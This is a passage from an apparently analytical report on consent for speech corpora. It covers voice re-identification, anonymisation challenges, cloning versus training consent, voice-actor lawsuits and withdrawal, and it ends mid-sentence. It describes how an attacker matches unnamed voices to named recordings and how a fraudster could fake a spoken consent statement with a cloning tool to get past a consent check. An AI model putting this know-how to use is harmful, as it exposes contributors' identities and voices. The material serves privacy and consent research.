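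Many collectors would struggle to ask a particular speaker about a new use, because they have deliberately cut the link between speakers and recordings, as the *AfriVoices-KE* team did. Cutting the link protects contributors if the files leak. A project that wants to ask again has to keep a list matching names to recordings, keep it secure for years and tell contributors that it exists.

Contact details alone aren't enough, however. Kyutai keeps volunteers' email addresses to document their consent and handle their requests, but it tells them to check its privacy policy frequently for changes, which hardly anyone will do. Emailing them about each important change would take little effort and bring the project closer to dynamic consent.

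Open release is a harder obstacle because once anyone can download a corpus, the collector no longer knows who is using it and can't tell contributors about new uses or make users respect a changed answer. Kyutai requires users of its dataset to check for withdrawals but can't guarantee that they will stop using the recordings. A dashboard switch marked "public release" would mislead contributors if turning it off didn't affect copies already downloaded. For an open corpus, it is more honest to give contributors a clear warning beforehand, like the one in AlbEmo, than to promise them continuing control.

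Somebody also has to run the consent system after the recording is over. *AccessShare* (2024), a study of data sharing with blind people, raises the questions of who would track consent over time and whether it ever expires. These questions are difficult for speech corpora because a research grant may end long before people stop using the data. Clayton and colleagues point out that even basic monitoring of data access often lacks lasting funding. Kyutai keeps training recordings for 15 years, which is a kind of expiry date, but the licence in its terms has no end date.

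Bridge2AI-Voice is probably the best placed of these projects to try dynamic consent. It recruits through clinics that may be able to reach patients again, gives each participant a lasting code, knows which researchers have signed for the data and can order them to destroy it. It would still have to offer participants choices and a simple way to change them. Its own staff would also have to send every new consent request, because researchers who use the data promise not to contact participants.

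## Can a speaker be identified from a recording without a name?

A contributor may accept wide sharing of her recordings because the consent form promises anonymity. NACC's *UDSv4 Digital Voice Consent & IRB Protocol* (2024), a template from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center for American dementia researchers, includes a sample sentence for telling participants that other researchers may receive their recordings, but "you will not be identified in any of these recordings". Another sample sentence, borrowed from an existing study, is a warning that a listener might recognise a participant from the sound of her voice, so a form that used both would contradict itself.

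The first sample sentence comes with a promise to give each person's data a study number, but this doesn't change the voice itself. NACC adds that it won't share recordings until it is confident that they are de-identified. This is a sensible precaution, but it could delay sharing for a long time.

### Matching unnamed voices to named ones

An attacker starts with the unnamed recordings and a second set of recordings with names attached, perhaps gathered from YouTube. Software turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers describing the voice. It then scores how similar each unnamed speaker is to each named one, and the attacker accepts matches above a threshold. With 1,000 unnamed speakers and 6,000 named ones, there are 6 million comparisons, so even a tiny error rate produces some false matches. A careful attacker therefore sets a high threshold and accepts that it will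 miss some true matches.

Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024), in *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, simulated this attack at the Mayo Clinic. They first used VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube with 7,363 speakers. In their main tests, only five of the unnamed speakers also appeared in the named set, in different recordings. The attack produced 0.02 false matches for each true one at about 100,000 comparisons and 1.41 at 6 million, so the chance that an accepted match was right fell from about 98% to 41%.

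Wiepert and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is small when the search is large, but a 41% chance that a match is correct could still help an attacker. On average, the largest search produced about five matches, two of them right. An attacker who began with 1,000 unnamed people would have about five names to look up, and could probably rule some out by listening to the recordings. Wrong matches could also do harm if someone attributed a patient's illness to a person who never took part.

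The result also depends heavily on how many of the unnamed people have named recordings in the attacker's set. If 50 of the 1,000 did instead of five, and the software found them at the same rate, it would make about 20 true matches and still only about three false ones, so 88% of its matches would be right. When Wiepert and colleagues put every unnamed speaker in the named set, more than 99% of the matches were right. Their assumption of a small overlap was reasonable for ordinary patients, since many people never post recordings of themselves, but it would be much less safe for a corpus of podcasters or politicians.

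### What the speaker is saying

The team then turned to 941 Mayo Clinic patients, most of whom had abnormal speech. These tests compared 55 unnamed speakers with up to 500 named ones, and again five people were in both groups. The named recordings were either of patients repeating sentences or of patients doing the same task as in the unnamed recordings. The percentages below apply the same formula to the published ratios:

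| Unnamed recording | Match is right, named recordings of sentences | Match is right, named recordings of the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 65% | 65% |
| Repeated words | 58% | 33% |
| "Puh-tuh-kuh" | 54% | 74% |
| One syllable, repeated fast | 11% | 46% |
| A long "aaah" | 1% | 72% |

There were 0.54 false matches for each true one with sentences and 98.5 with a held vowel, which made the vowel matches nearly worthless. Held vowels therefore seem safe to share only while attackers have no named recordings of them. Once attackers do, the held vowel becomes one of the easier speaking tasks to match, possibly because people vary it less than a sentence.

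The vowel result is little reassurance about speech corpora, because nearly all of them contain sentences or conversation. The 65% for sentences is surprisingly low for such a small search. Wiepert and colleagues suggest that the patients were harder to tell apart because they had speech disorders, the clips were short and everyone said the same sentence. They also used a more lenient threshold than in the celebrity tests, which would let through more false matches.

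### Why the risk may have grown

The simulated attacker had no information about the speakers except their voices. Many corpora publish gender, age band and home region, which an attacker can use to skip most of the comparisons. In an example from Wiepert and colleagues, comparing only men with men cuts 6 million comparisons to 1.5 million. Comparing women with women takes another 1.5 million, so gender alone halves the work. Accuracy may improve less, since software seldom confuses men with women anyway. A rare accent or diagnosis would narrow the search much further.

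Identifying a woman in the corpus is far easier for someone who already knows she took part. He needs only one recording of her, such as a voicemail, to compare with every speaker. At the false match rate in the celebrity tests, about four in 10 million, a search of 1,000 unnamed speakers would produce a false match roughly once in 2,400 attempts. The software might still miss her, but he could be fairly sure of any match it found.

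The attacker also had only one clip per unnamed speaker, but corpora often link all of a person's clips with a code, and more speech usually makes someone easier to recognise. When the team averaged patients' recordings across all tasks, the matches got worse, probably because the vowels and syllables, which an attacker could leave out, outweighed the useful sentences.

As people post more videos, more contributors will have named recordings online, but each match won't necessarily be more reliable, because a larger set of named recordings also creates more chances for error. If the set and the number of contributors in it both double, the share of correct matches stays about the same, but the attacker identifies twice as many people. Wiepert and colleagues point to companies that have scraped billions of photographs to build face search tools. A similar tool for voices could expose people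 in a public medical corpus even if nobody meant to attack it.

Speaker recognition has also improved, as the benchmark results given earlier show. In 2026, 42 teams took part in TidyVoice, a challenge on the harder task of recognising a speaker across languages. Progress on this task could make it easier to match a woman's corpus recordings in her first language to videos she posts in English.

However, the software in the 2024 study had already trained on most of the celebrity recordings, which probably made the attack look stronger than it was. The study is still a useful baseline, but a collector shouldn't quote its description of the risk as "small" to people whose recordings will circulate for decades.

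### Disguising the voice

Voice anonymisation tries to replace the speaker's voice while keeping the words. One method transcribes the speech and uses a synthesiser to read the transcript in another voice. Another method, voice conversion, separates the words from the original voice and replaces that voice with a new one. Conversion can preserve more of the original tone and emotion, but it may also leave more clues to the speaker's identity.

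The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition that began in 2020, tests these methods with software that acts as an attacker and judges whether disguised clips come from the same person. The challenge reports the software's equal error rate. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) explains that 0% means the attacker can identify every speaker and 50% means it is guessing.

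Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, report that the best of 36 systems in the 2024 challenge reached 49.5%, compared with 4.6% for undisguised speech. It used the transcribe-and-read method and kept the words largely intact. However, software that recognised a speaker's emotion 71% of the time in the original recordings did so only 31% of the time in the disguised ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four emotions.

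Those privacy scores were measured against a fairly weak attacker. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up contest that invited teams to break seven of the systems. The best attacks cut the attackers' error rates by 25% to 44%, and the organisers concluded that they had overestimated the protection. The best systems still kept the error rate above 25%, which the organisers call moderate protection.

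For the 2026 challenge, the organisers trained a stronger attacker on about 9,000 hours of converted speech. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, give its results against four standard methods for English:

| Method | Speaker error rate (higher is more private) | Words wrong | Emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 3.9% | 1.8% | 71% |
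| Simple signal processing | 4.7% | 10.0% | 53% |
| Speech sounds transcribed, then resynthesised | 16.9% | 4.3% | 35% |
| Audio tokens in a new voice | 14.3% | 5.9% | 43% |
| Compressed speech content in a new voice | 21.3% | 4.4% | 38% |

Signal processing garbles words and hides almost nothing about the speaker's identity. The other methods offer some protection, but the last one scored 34% against the 2024 attacker.

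Newer methods have the same problem. In *LiveAnon*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a system that disguises speech with a half-second delay. An attacker trying to identify the speakers had an error rate of 48.8% when trained on ordinary speech, and 32.3% when trained on speech that the system had disguised. The 2026 attacker's error rate was 18.0%. Part of the drop to 18.0% may come from changes in the test, which now includes pairs of speakers of different genders. A collector who had relied on the first figure would still have badly underestimated the risk, and couldn't have recalled the recordings to disguise them better.

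Timing, rhythm and accent can still identify a speaker whose voice has been disguised. Protection also varies between people. One 2024 system had an error rate of 34% for women but 20% for men, and Tomashenko and colleagues warn that a good average can hide individuals who remain easy to identify. Collectors therefore can't tell a particular contributor how safe she is.

Stronger protection tends to reduce speech recognition accuracy more in languages other than English. In tests on French, Spanish, English and German, one of the 2026 systems averaged a speaker error rate of 40.5%, but the share of words that a recogniser got wrong rose from 5.7% to 22%. The system also protected German speakers better than English speakers, with speaker error rates of 47% and 23%.

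A more promising approach is to prove a limit on what any attacker can learn, instead of testing one attacker at a time. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) describes a method that has such a guarantee and was competitive with many of the 2024 entries on that year's benchmark. A guarantee would suit permanent release better than a test score because it doesn't depend on which attacker the benchmark's organisers chose.

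Whether a collector should disguise voices depends on what the recordings are for. In speech recognition, a few more wrong words could be acceptable, though the corpus would lose some of the variety that makes recognisers robust. Disguise makes little sense for a synthesis corpus when the developer wants the speaker's own voice. In *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, a company representative said of medical recordings, "I can't change the voice because… then it's not useful." This may be too pessimistic, since Tomashenko and colleagues cite work that disguised disordered speech while preserving its diagnostic value. But the challenge's tests use audiobooks and actors, so a clinic can learn little from them about its patients.

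### Sharing measurements instead of audio

Some projects withhold the audio and publish data computed from it instead. How well this protects speakers varies widely with the type of data. Publishing speaker embeddings protects them least, because an attacker would otherwise have to compute the embeddings as the first step in identifying someone.

Sharing spectrograms instead of audio doesn't reliably hide a speaker's identity either. The software in the 2024 challenge identified speakers from filter-bank features, which are a kind of spectrogram. Bridge2AI-Voice thins out the spectrograms it shares, but an attacker could do the same to spectrograms of named recordings and train software on the results, much as the challenge attackers trained theirs on disguised speech. So the project's ban on identifying participants still matters.

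Even data meant to represent only the words can retain traces of the voice. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on a speech recogniser's internal features to tell 40 speakers apart. It identified the right speaker in 29% of clips, compared with 2.5% by guessing. Features from an earlier anonymisation system gave 33%. These identifications are far from certain, but the classifier was very basic, and the features should ideally have revealed nothing about the speaker.

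Pitch can also leak identity. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) applied a new privacy measure to pitch, speaker embeddings and representations of individual speech sounds, and found leaks that did not show up in equal error rates. A single average pitch for a whole recording should reveal much less than a spectrogram, but it still adds to any age, region or diagnosis published with the corpus. Transcripts can identify speakers too, because people may mention their names, employers or home towns.

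### What a form can truthfully say

A collector can promise not to publish names, to remove identifying details that people say aloud, and to release recordings only to approved users who agree not to identify anyone. It can't promise that nobody will ever identify a contributor, because that depends on other people's software and on what else she has posted. Whether her recording is legally anonymous is a separate question.

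The form also shouldn't give a percentage for the risk of re-identification. Wiepert and colleagues point out that this risk changes over time and is hard to quantify, which they consider a problem for consent to public release in general. A figure based on today's software could be out of date within two years, as the anonymisation results show. It would also be wrong for many readers, since someone with a podcast is easier to identify than someone who has never posted a video.

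A consent form would be more useful if it said plainly, "We will not publish your name, but your voice could still identify you. Someone who knows you might recognise it. Software might match it to other recordings of you, such as videos online, and this will probably get easier." The form should add that contributors are easier to find if they tell people they took part. If the corpus is open, it should also say that anyone can try to match the voices to other recordings and that the collector can't stop them.

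## Does consent to speech training cover voice cloning?

Agreeing to speech training shouldn't count as agreeing to voice cloning unless the consent form says so. A woman who lets a company train a speech model on her recordings may expect it to learn how people talk in general, and be dismayed to hear it speak in her voice. The wording of the form often doesn't help, because "training" covers fine-tuning a model on her recordings to copy her voice, but not giving an already trained model a short clip of her voice to imitate.

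### Three ways to use a clip

Developers can train a general speech synthesiser on a contributor's clips mixed with those of thousands of other people. The model won't normally sound like that contributor unless someone gives it a sample of the contributor's voice.

In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing speech synthesiser further on one person's recordings until it speaks in that person's voice. It can then produce the voice without a sample. Fine-tuning usually takes minutes or hours of speech, preferably recorded in consistent conditions, though there is no fixed minimum.

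Zero-shot synthesis needs the least audio, because the finished model gets no further training. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) reports that some systems can now clone a voice from a single sentence.

| Use of her recordings | Speech needed from her | Does the result sound like her? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general synthesiser on many voices | No minimum, since other people supply nearly all of it | Not without a sample |
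| Fine-tuning a model on her voice | Usually minutes to hours | Yes |
| Giving a finished model her clip as a sample | A few seconds | Yes |

Permission to "train" on a speaker's recordings literally covers fine-tuning a model on that speaker's voice alone, which produces a lasting copy of the voice. It doesn't cover zero-shot imitation, in which a model imitates the voice from a clip without further training, although the effect on the speaker is much the same. Collectors should therefore ask on the consent form whether anyone may generate speech that sounds like the speaker, whatever the method.

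### The same files, a new use

The difference between speech training and voice cloning caused a dispute at Common Voice in 2023, the year Microsoft announced the zero-shot system VALL-E. In a forum thread titled *Explicitly forbidding/limiting TTS usage?*, a volunteer who posts as bozden asked the project to restrict the use of its recordings for text-to-speech (TTS).

Bozden represented a language community and had persuaded hundreds of people to record their voices. This had seemed safe at the time because the project was collecting speech for recognition, and making a good synthetic voice took hours of studio-quality audio from one speaker. Bozden had supported the public-domain licence on the understanding that each voice would only slightly change a model's parameters.

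By 2023, some of bozden's friends and relatives, most of them women, had each contributed several hours of speech that could now be used for synthesis. Bozden had told volunteers that nobody could identify them if they kept their real names off the site, but no longer believed it. One fear in the thread was that their voices would end up in sex robots or animated pornography.

Another participant, kathyreid, explained that people could now do more with the same recordings. The best synthetic voices had once needed tens or hundreds of hours of recordings from a single speaker, whereas new models needed a few seconds. Microsoft hadn't released VALL-E's code, but plenty of other synthesis software was free, and websites had made it much easier to run. Companies also wanted more voices for avatars, car consoles and online videos, preferably without paying royalties.

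The licence had allowed speech synthesis from the start, so nobody had broken the rules. But the volunteers and the people who recruited them had weighed only the risks of the technology they knew about. This is a clear case of the expiry problem that Ploug and Holm describe in biobanks.

### A clause, a menu or a trust

Bozden first proposed a short addition to the terms of use. People who downloaded the data already had to promise not to identify the speakers, and the addition would have made them also promise not to "use it to clone individual voices". The project closed the request, commenting that nobody can add restrictions to a Creative Commons licence, and a team member moved the discussion to the forum as a question of policy.

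The comment was correct about the licence, but bozden reasonably replied that if extra restrictions were impossible, the existing ban on identifying speakers was invalid too. A collector can put both bans in a download contract without changing the licence, though neither would bind someone who got the files elsewhere. Kathyreid pointed out that Hugging Face already hosted a copy of the dataset, and doubted that Hugging Face or Mozilla would want to police its use.

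Some other ideas in the thread would have done little to prevent cloning. One was to remove the codes that link a speaker's clips. That would have made it harder to gather hours of one voice for fine-tuning, but zero-shot synthesis needs only one clip. Researchers would also have lost a way to check the data for bias. Another idea was a licence requiring users to share the dataset on the same terms, which would have allowed cloning by anyone who met that condition.

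Kathyreid proposed a data trust, a body that looks after the recordings and allows only the uses contributors have approved. Each volunteer could permit speech recognition, speech synthesis or both. In biobank terms, this is tiered consent with someone responsible for enforcing it. Kathyreid acknowledged that the arrangement would be cumbersome with tens of thousands of contributors, and did not explain how the trust would enforce its terms, writing only "(somehow)".

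A participant called cjbaker objected to treating all synthesis as a threat. A synthesiser trained on many people can speak in a voice that belongs to none of them. For several languages, Common Voice might be the best or only material for building one. Blind people rely on synthesisers to use computers, so a ban meant to protect speakers of a small language could deprive blind speakers of that language of a tool that English speakers take for granted. Cjbaker still supported giving volunteers a choice, including the option to donate to the public domain as before.

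Bozden agreed that cloning was the real concern and softened the thread's title, but still had some concerns about general training. A company that trains a synthesiser on thousands of voices may be building a tool that someone else uses to copy one of those voices. Bozden compared this to making guns and handing them out without keeping records. Cjbaker saw no comparison with gun violence if people volunteered knowing the possible uses.

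Both had a point, and a consent menu could reflect it by offering recognition, general synthesis and imitation of the contributor's own voice as separate choices. But such a menu can't do much for an open corpus, because anyone who downloads a clip can use it as a sample for cloning, whatever the speaker ticked. To make the third choice meaningful, the collector would have to control access to the recordings of people who refuse imitation, or at least require every user to accept the ban.

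Common Voice has kept its public-domain licence. A stricter licence for new recordings would not have restricted those already released. Bozden worried that a forum was a poor place to settle the matter, because people who use the data might take a more relaxed view than those who donated it. Bozden estimated that 99% of the community knew little about AI, so most were unlikely to join a debate about zero-shot models.

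### What happens to professionals' recordings

Voice actors also lose track of their recordings, even though they work under contracts. For *PRAC3*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha interviewed 20 American voice actors with four to 20 years' experience.

The actors saw auditions as one of the riskiest stages. One said that samples usually last one to five minutes and that the industry trusts clients not to use them for anything else. Five of the 20 reported hearing audition recordings in released work. This reuse doesn't involve cloning, but a minute of clean speech is also more than enough for zero-shot imitation. Some actors mentioned putting beeps in their samples to spoil them for other uses, but most rejected the idea because they might lose the job.

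One man recorded the original male voice of a large technology company's assistant under a contract that covered use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He learned from his daughter and a friend that the company was renting his voice to others, and it appeared in commercials, explainer videos and a video game. The contract gave the company blanket consent. He signed it willingly and without a lawyer, and says he didn't understand how the company would use his voice.

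More careful wording doesn't always reach the people who need to read it. Another actor's video game contract had a "No-AI" clause, but the developers never saw it and synthesised the actor's voice. In an audiobook contract, a clause allowing voice replication was in an attachment that the publisher signed but the actor never saw.

The actors also complained about clients who use AI for small corrections instead of hiring the actor again. An actor might accept this for one mispronounced name but object to it for a whole chapter, so a clause that simply allows or forbids AI would be too crude.

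These interviews show how misuse can happen but not how often it does. The researchers' list of incidents also mixes things that happened to the actors with things they feared, such as scammers cloning a child's voice. Some actors could only suspect misuse. One woman heard a voice like hers in a political advertisement she had never recorded. It might have been a clone or another actor.

### Two cases without a final answer

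Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, a company that sells AI voiceovers. They say they made recordings for limited purposes, and that Lovo then cloned their voices and sold the clones. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York let much of the case continue. Pollock Cohen (2025), the actors' law firm, lists the surviving claims as breach of contract, violations of New York's laws on privacy and deceptive business practices, and one copyright claim.

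The judge rejected the argument that federal copyright protected the voices themselves, according to the BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) adds that the actors could rewrite their copyright claims about AI training, and concludes that state law matters a great deal. The ruling is a good reason to write the purpose of a recording into the agreement, because an actor who can show a breach of that agreement doesn't have to persuade a court that she owns her voice.

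Lovo then filed for bankruptcy, and the judge paused the case on 28 May 2026, before a hearing on the company's latest request to dismiss it. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. Even if the actors win, there may be little money to collect, especially since they also sued on behalf of others. A contract therefore gives contributors less protection if the company that made the promise no longer exists.

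David Greene, a former host on the American radio network NPR, sued Google in January 2026, alleging that the male voice in NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations, imitates his own. Google says it based the voice on a paid professional actor. Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice* reports that the lawsuit cites a software analysis giving 53–60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on Greene's recordings. Such weak evidence shows how hard it can be for a speaker to prove where a synthetic voice came from.

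Greene may not need to prove that Google trained its AI on his recordings. *Google suffers another legal setback* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case back to a state court in July 2026 because it concerned the AI voice's likeness to his rather than the recordings used for training. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge refused in October to dismiss the case at an early stage. No court has yet decided whether Google copied his voice.

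Journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators in Illinois have sued companies including Amazon, Apple and ElevenLabs over training itself, under the state's biometric privacy law, according to Capitol News Illinois. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that Google and Meta asked judges in the summer of 2026 to dismiss the cases against them.

### Laws against imitation

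Several countries have begun to protect voices directly from imitation, which could help people whose consent forms say nothing about cloning. On 30 September 2026, a Tokyo court recognised a right to one's voice for the first time in Japan. Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime voice actor, had objected to a TikTok account that used what he said was a clone of his voice to narrate more than 180 videos. The presiding judge called the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait".

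Tsuda still lost his demand to have the videos removed, because the account had already closed. Reports differ on whether the court found that the account had infringed his rights. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, quotes the judge in terms that suggest it had. The Tokyo Ticker (2026), in *Your voice is not a genre*, says the court set out a general rule without deciding whether anyone had infringed his rights.

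The rule covers unauthorised use that is obviously meant to exploit a voice's commercial appeal. This helps a famous actor, but a volunteer who read sentences into a phone app would struggle to show that her voice had commercial appeal. A company might have chosen her voice because nobody would recognise it.

A bill in the US Congress, the NO FAKES Act, would go further by creating a federal right to an individual's voice and likeness. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of dealing with the real privacy harms.

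Congress may not act soon. In September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn's bill to let people sue over deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Denmark's government has introduced its own bill, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

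### Asking just before the voice is cloned

Some companies ask the speaker for consent before anyone clones her voice, whatever she agreed to when she made the recordings. This resembles specific consent, because she approves one use by one named company or model.

Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* describes how to fine-tune a synthesiser on one person's voice. The speaker records a set statement in which she gives her name and says she is aware that a named company will use her recordings "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice". The customer submits the recording with the speaker's name and the company's name, both of which must match the statement. Microsoft also uses the recording to check that the same person speaks in the fine-tuning data. Microsoft requires the same statement for its personal voice service, where the speaker can record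 it on the website or the customer can upload a recording.

The check would catch a customer who submitted a colleague's consent with a celebrity's recordings. The wording is weaker than the process, though, because being aware of something isn't the same as agreeing to it, and the statement doesn't limit what the company may make the voice say or how long it may use the voice.

Hugging Face has published a demonstration of what it calls a voice consent gate, which works as follows:

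1. A language model writes a new sentence in which the speaker consents to the use of her voice with a named model. It adds a second sentence on some everyday subject, to capture a wider range of speech sounds.
2. The speaker reads both aloud. Hugging Face recommends accepting only live microphone recordings, so that nobody can submit an old or edited file.
3. A speech recogniser checks that she said the right words.
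4. If she did, the cloning model opens and uses that same recording as its sample.

The last step ensures that the person who gives consent is the person whose voice the model copies. Requiring a new sentence each time also prevents someone from using an old recording, whereas Microsoft's statement is always the same. But once the consent is accepted, the user can type any text, so the speaker has approved the clone without knowing what it will say.

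Hugging Face admits that someone could use another synthesiser to fake the consent sentence. A fraudster could take one clip of a speaker from an open corpus, use a cloning tool that doesn't check for consent to produce the consent statement Microsoft requires in her voice, and submit it with the rest of her clips. Comparing the voices wouldn't expose the fraud, because all the recordings would sound like her. Microsoft would need some other safeguard, such as software that detects synthetic speech or careful vetting of the customer.

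These consent checks are still worth having because many people who clone voices aren't determined fraudsters. A check forces an advertising agency, for example, to contact the speaker, and leaves a record if she later disputes the use. It can't replace the consent people give when they contribute recordings to a corpus, because it protects them only from people who use cloning tools that include one.

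### If any clip will do, does one corpus matter?

A collector might argue that banning cloning in its consent form is pointless because anyone can copy a voice from a few seconds of a video or voicemail. This is largely right for targeted fraud. A criminal who wants to impersonate a woman in a call to her mother needs to know who the woman is, so a video that names her is more useful to him than an unnamed clip in a corpus of thousands. He could still clone her voice if she refused to contribute to the corpus, so her refusal would do little to stop him.

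The argument is also strong for people who already speak in public. One participant in the Common Voice thread worried about ordinary members of the community but not about politicians, because politicians speak everywhere and nobody needs Common Voice to imitate them.

Many of those people may have no other recordings online, so a speech corpus may make their voices available to strangers for the first time. It also supplies clean, labelled audio, often with hours of speech under one speaker's code. The age, gender and accent labels that help researchers check for bias would also help a company find, for example, a young woman with a particular regional accent whose voice it could clone.

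A company that wants a pleasant voice for a car or a video game, and would rather not pay royalties, doesn't need to know who the speaker is. Taking a voice from a stranger's video carries legal risks, while an open corpus comes with a licence that appears to permit the use. The corpus's consent terms matter most in this case, because a business with lawyers is much more likely than a fraudster to read and obey them.

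## What can be undone when a speaker withdraws?

A collector can delete its own copies of a recording and leave it out of later releases. It can ask people who downloaded the recording to delete it too, but usually can't make them. Removing the recording's influence from a trained model normally means retraining the model without it. Even retraining won't stop a zero-shot synthesiser from copying the speaker's voice, because it can imitate people it never trained on.

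### The collector's own files

When a speaker withdraws consent, the collector first has to find their recordings, which can be difficult if it has separated speakers' names from the clips.

Common Voice volunteers can record without an account, and those who have one can delete it on the website. But according to an older Mozilla help page, deleting the account leaves the recordings in the database in anonymous form. Volunteers who want to remove both have to contact the project before deleting the account, because afterwards nobody can tell which clips are theirs. Mozilla adds that "data integrity issues" may prevent it from honouring every request, but doesn't explain what these are.

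Volunteers can't easily find their own clips. In *How can i have my own voices?*, a volunteer, Ardin, asked for copies of only their own recordings. The project replied that its releases don't connect recordings to usernames, and someone suggested that Europeans could make a request under data protection law. Leaving out usernames protects volunteers from strangers but makes it hard for them to check that a deletion has worked.

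Withdrawals are easier for Kyutai to handle because its project was small and it has volunteers' email addresses. It received 374 submissions between June 2025 and February 2026, and 228 voices passed its checks. If a volunteer withdraws, Kyutai promises to delete the data it processes on the basis of her consent. However, it also archives her recording and embedding to document that consent, which it treats as a legal obligation. The promise doesn't clearly cover this archive or the recordings from the identity check. A collector may need proof that someone agreed, but a dated consent record would usually be enough, without keeping the voice itself.

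### Later releases and downloaded copies

Common Voice publishes a new version every three months, so it can drop a withdrawn clip fairly quickly. Earlier versions, which may still contain the clip, are harder to deal with. The project once stopped offering them for direct download, but handling requests by email didn't work well. Mozilla then announced in *Need an old version of the dataset?* that direct downloads were back, though probably not for long. Since moving to Mozilla Data Collective, it has invited researchers who need a particular version to get in touch.

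Mozilla Common Voice has reached version 26.0, so an early volunteer's recordings could be in many versions of the dataset. Researchers may need the old versions to repeat an experiment, but a withdrawn clip will stay in them unless Mozilla removes it.

To reach people who already have copies, a collector needs to know who they are. Common Voice keeps a list of downloaders for the "right to be forgotten", according to information the project supplied for *MCV (Common Voice)*, its entry in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's register of open technology projects. Mozilla could use the list to write to people who downloaded a version containing the woman's clip, but the list probably has gaps. Hugging Face, for example, asked people for contact details before they downloaded earlier releases, and anyone who got the files from a friend may not be on any list. The datasheet for Mozilla Data Collective's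 *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) forbids sharing the English dataset, which has about 2.6 million clips from 99,724 speakers. If everyone obeyed, the list would have fewer gaps, but the public-domain licence makes the ban hard to enforce.

Mozilla also seems to have little power to make the people on the list delete withdrawn recordings. Under Mozilla Data Collective's terms, users must delete their datasets if Mozilla closes their account, unless the dataset's licence says otherwise, but the terms don't require deletion when a speaker withdraws. Kyutai requires users of its voice collection to check for withdrawals, but it probably can't alert them because Hugging Face doesn't track the collection's downloads. A collector needs both a list of users and a rule that they must delete withdrawn recordings.

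Volunteers may also get different answers depending on which document they read. Kyutai says in its terms of use only that it will try to remove a withdrawn recording from its internal databases and "any pending release", while its privacy policy also covers datasets it has already published. Mozilla Data Collective gives some people a right to delete personal information, but describes the released Common Voice audio as "not reasonably linkable by a listener to any individual or device". That description covers only human listeners, not software that matches voices. It also suggests that the platform might not treat a clip as personal information, so a volunteer would probably do better to contact Common Voice directly.

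Withdrawals sometimes reach other people's datasets. In *MCV_train_list_update* on Hugging Face, the user m-wosik deleted entries for clips that Common Voice had removed at speakers' request, and another user accepted the change. This worked because someone compared the list with the newer Common Voice release.

### Embeddings and synthetic speech

Deleting the original audio isn't enough if the collector has made other files from it. Kyutai, for example, publishes an embedding of each voice for one of its synthesis models, and a cleaned-up version of the audio for some datasets. An embedding can set a synthesiser's voice, so someone who deleted a speaker's recording but kept the embedding could still generate speech that sounds like that speaker, at least with that model.

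Hugging Face lists 82 apps that use Kyutai's voice collection. If Kyutai deletes a speaker's voice after she withdraws, apps that load the voices from the collection each time they run should lose it, but apps with their own copies won't.

Kyutai counts the artificial recordings it makes of a volunteer's voice as her personal data, so its deletion promise should include them. To keep that promise, Kyutai has to know which volunteer each artificial recording came from. But it has no way to find all the synthetic speech that other people have made with her voice.

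### Training the model again

Kyutai does not promise to change models already trained on a withdrawn recording. During training, the recording slightly changed the model's numerical settings, and every later change built on that one. The trained model doesn't normally store the recording as a file that someone can delete.

The surest way to remove the clip's influence is to train a new model from scratch on everything else. Researchers call this exact unlearning, and it takes about as much computation as the original training. For Whisper, it would mean training on 680,000 hours of audio again to remove ten seconds. This is hard to justify for one person, especially since a speech recogniser can't speak in her voice. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to remove her clip from the training data before building the next version, which takes very little extra work if a new version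 is planned anyway.

Retraining one model doesn't change others that people have built from it. F5-TTS, for instance, is a zero-shot synthesiser that anyone can download. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) and *Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both describe experiments that involved training modified versions of it. If a speaker withdrew from the original training data and the developers retrained F5-TTS, those modified versions would stay the same. Their owners would have to rebuild them from the new model. The same problem arises if someone has trained another model on synthetic speech from the old one.

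Even full retraining may do little for a speaker who is worried about cloning. For *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a zero-shot synthesiser called VoiceBox on 50,000 hours of English speech. They chose ten speakers at random, with an average of 20 minutes of audio each, and trained a new model without their recordings. When given samples of the ten speakers, the original model produced speech with an average similarity of 0.708 to the samples, based on speaker embeddings. The new model scored 0.687, so it could imitate the speakers almost as well without having been trained on their recordings.

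### Teaching a model not to imitate someone

Approximate unlearning changes an existing model instead of starting again. Kim and colleagues developed a version called teacher-guided unlearning, which works as follows:

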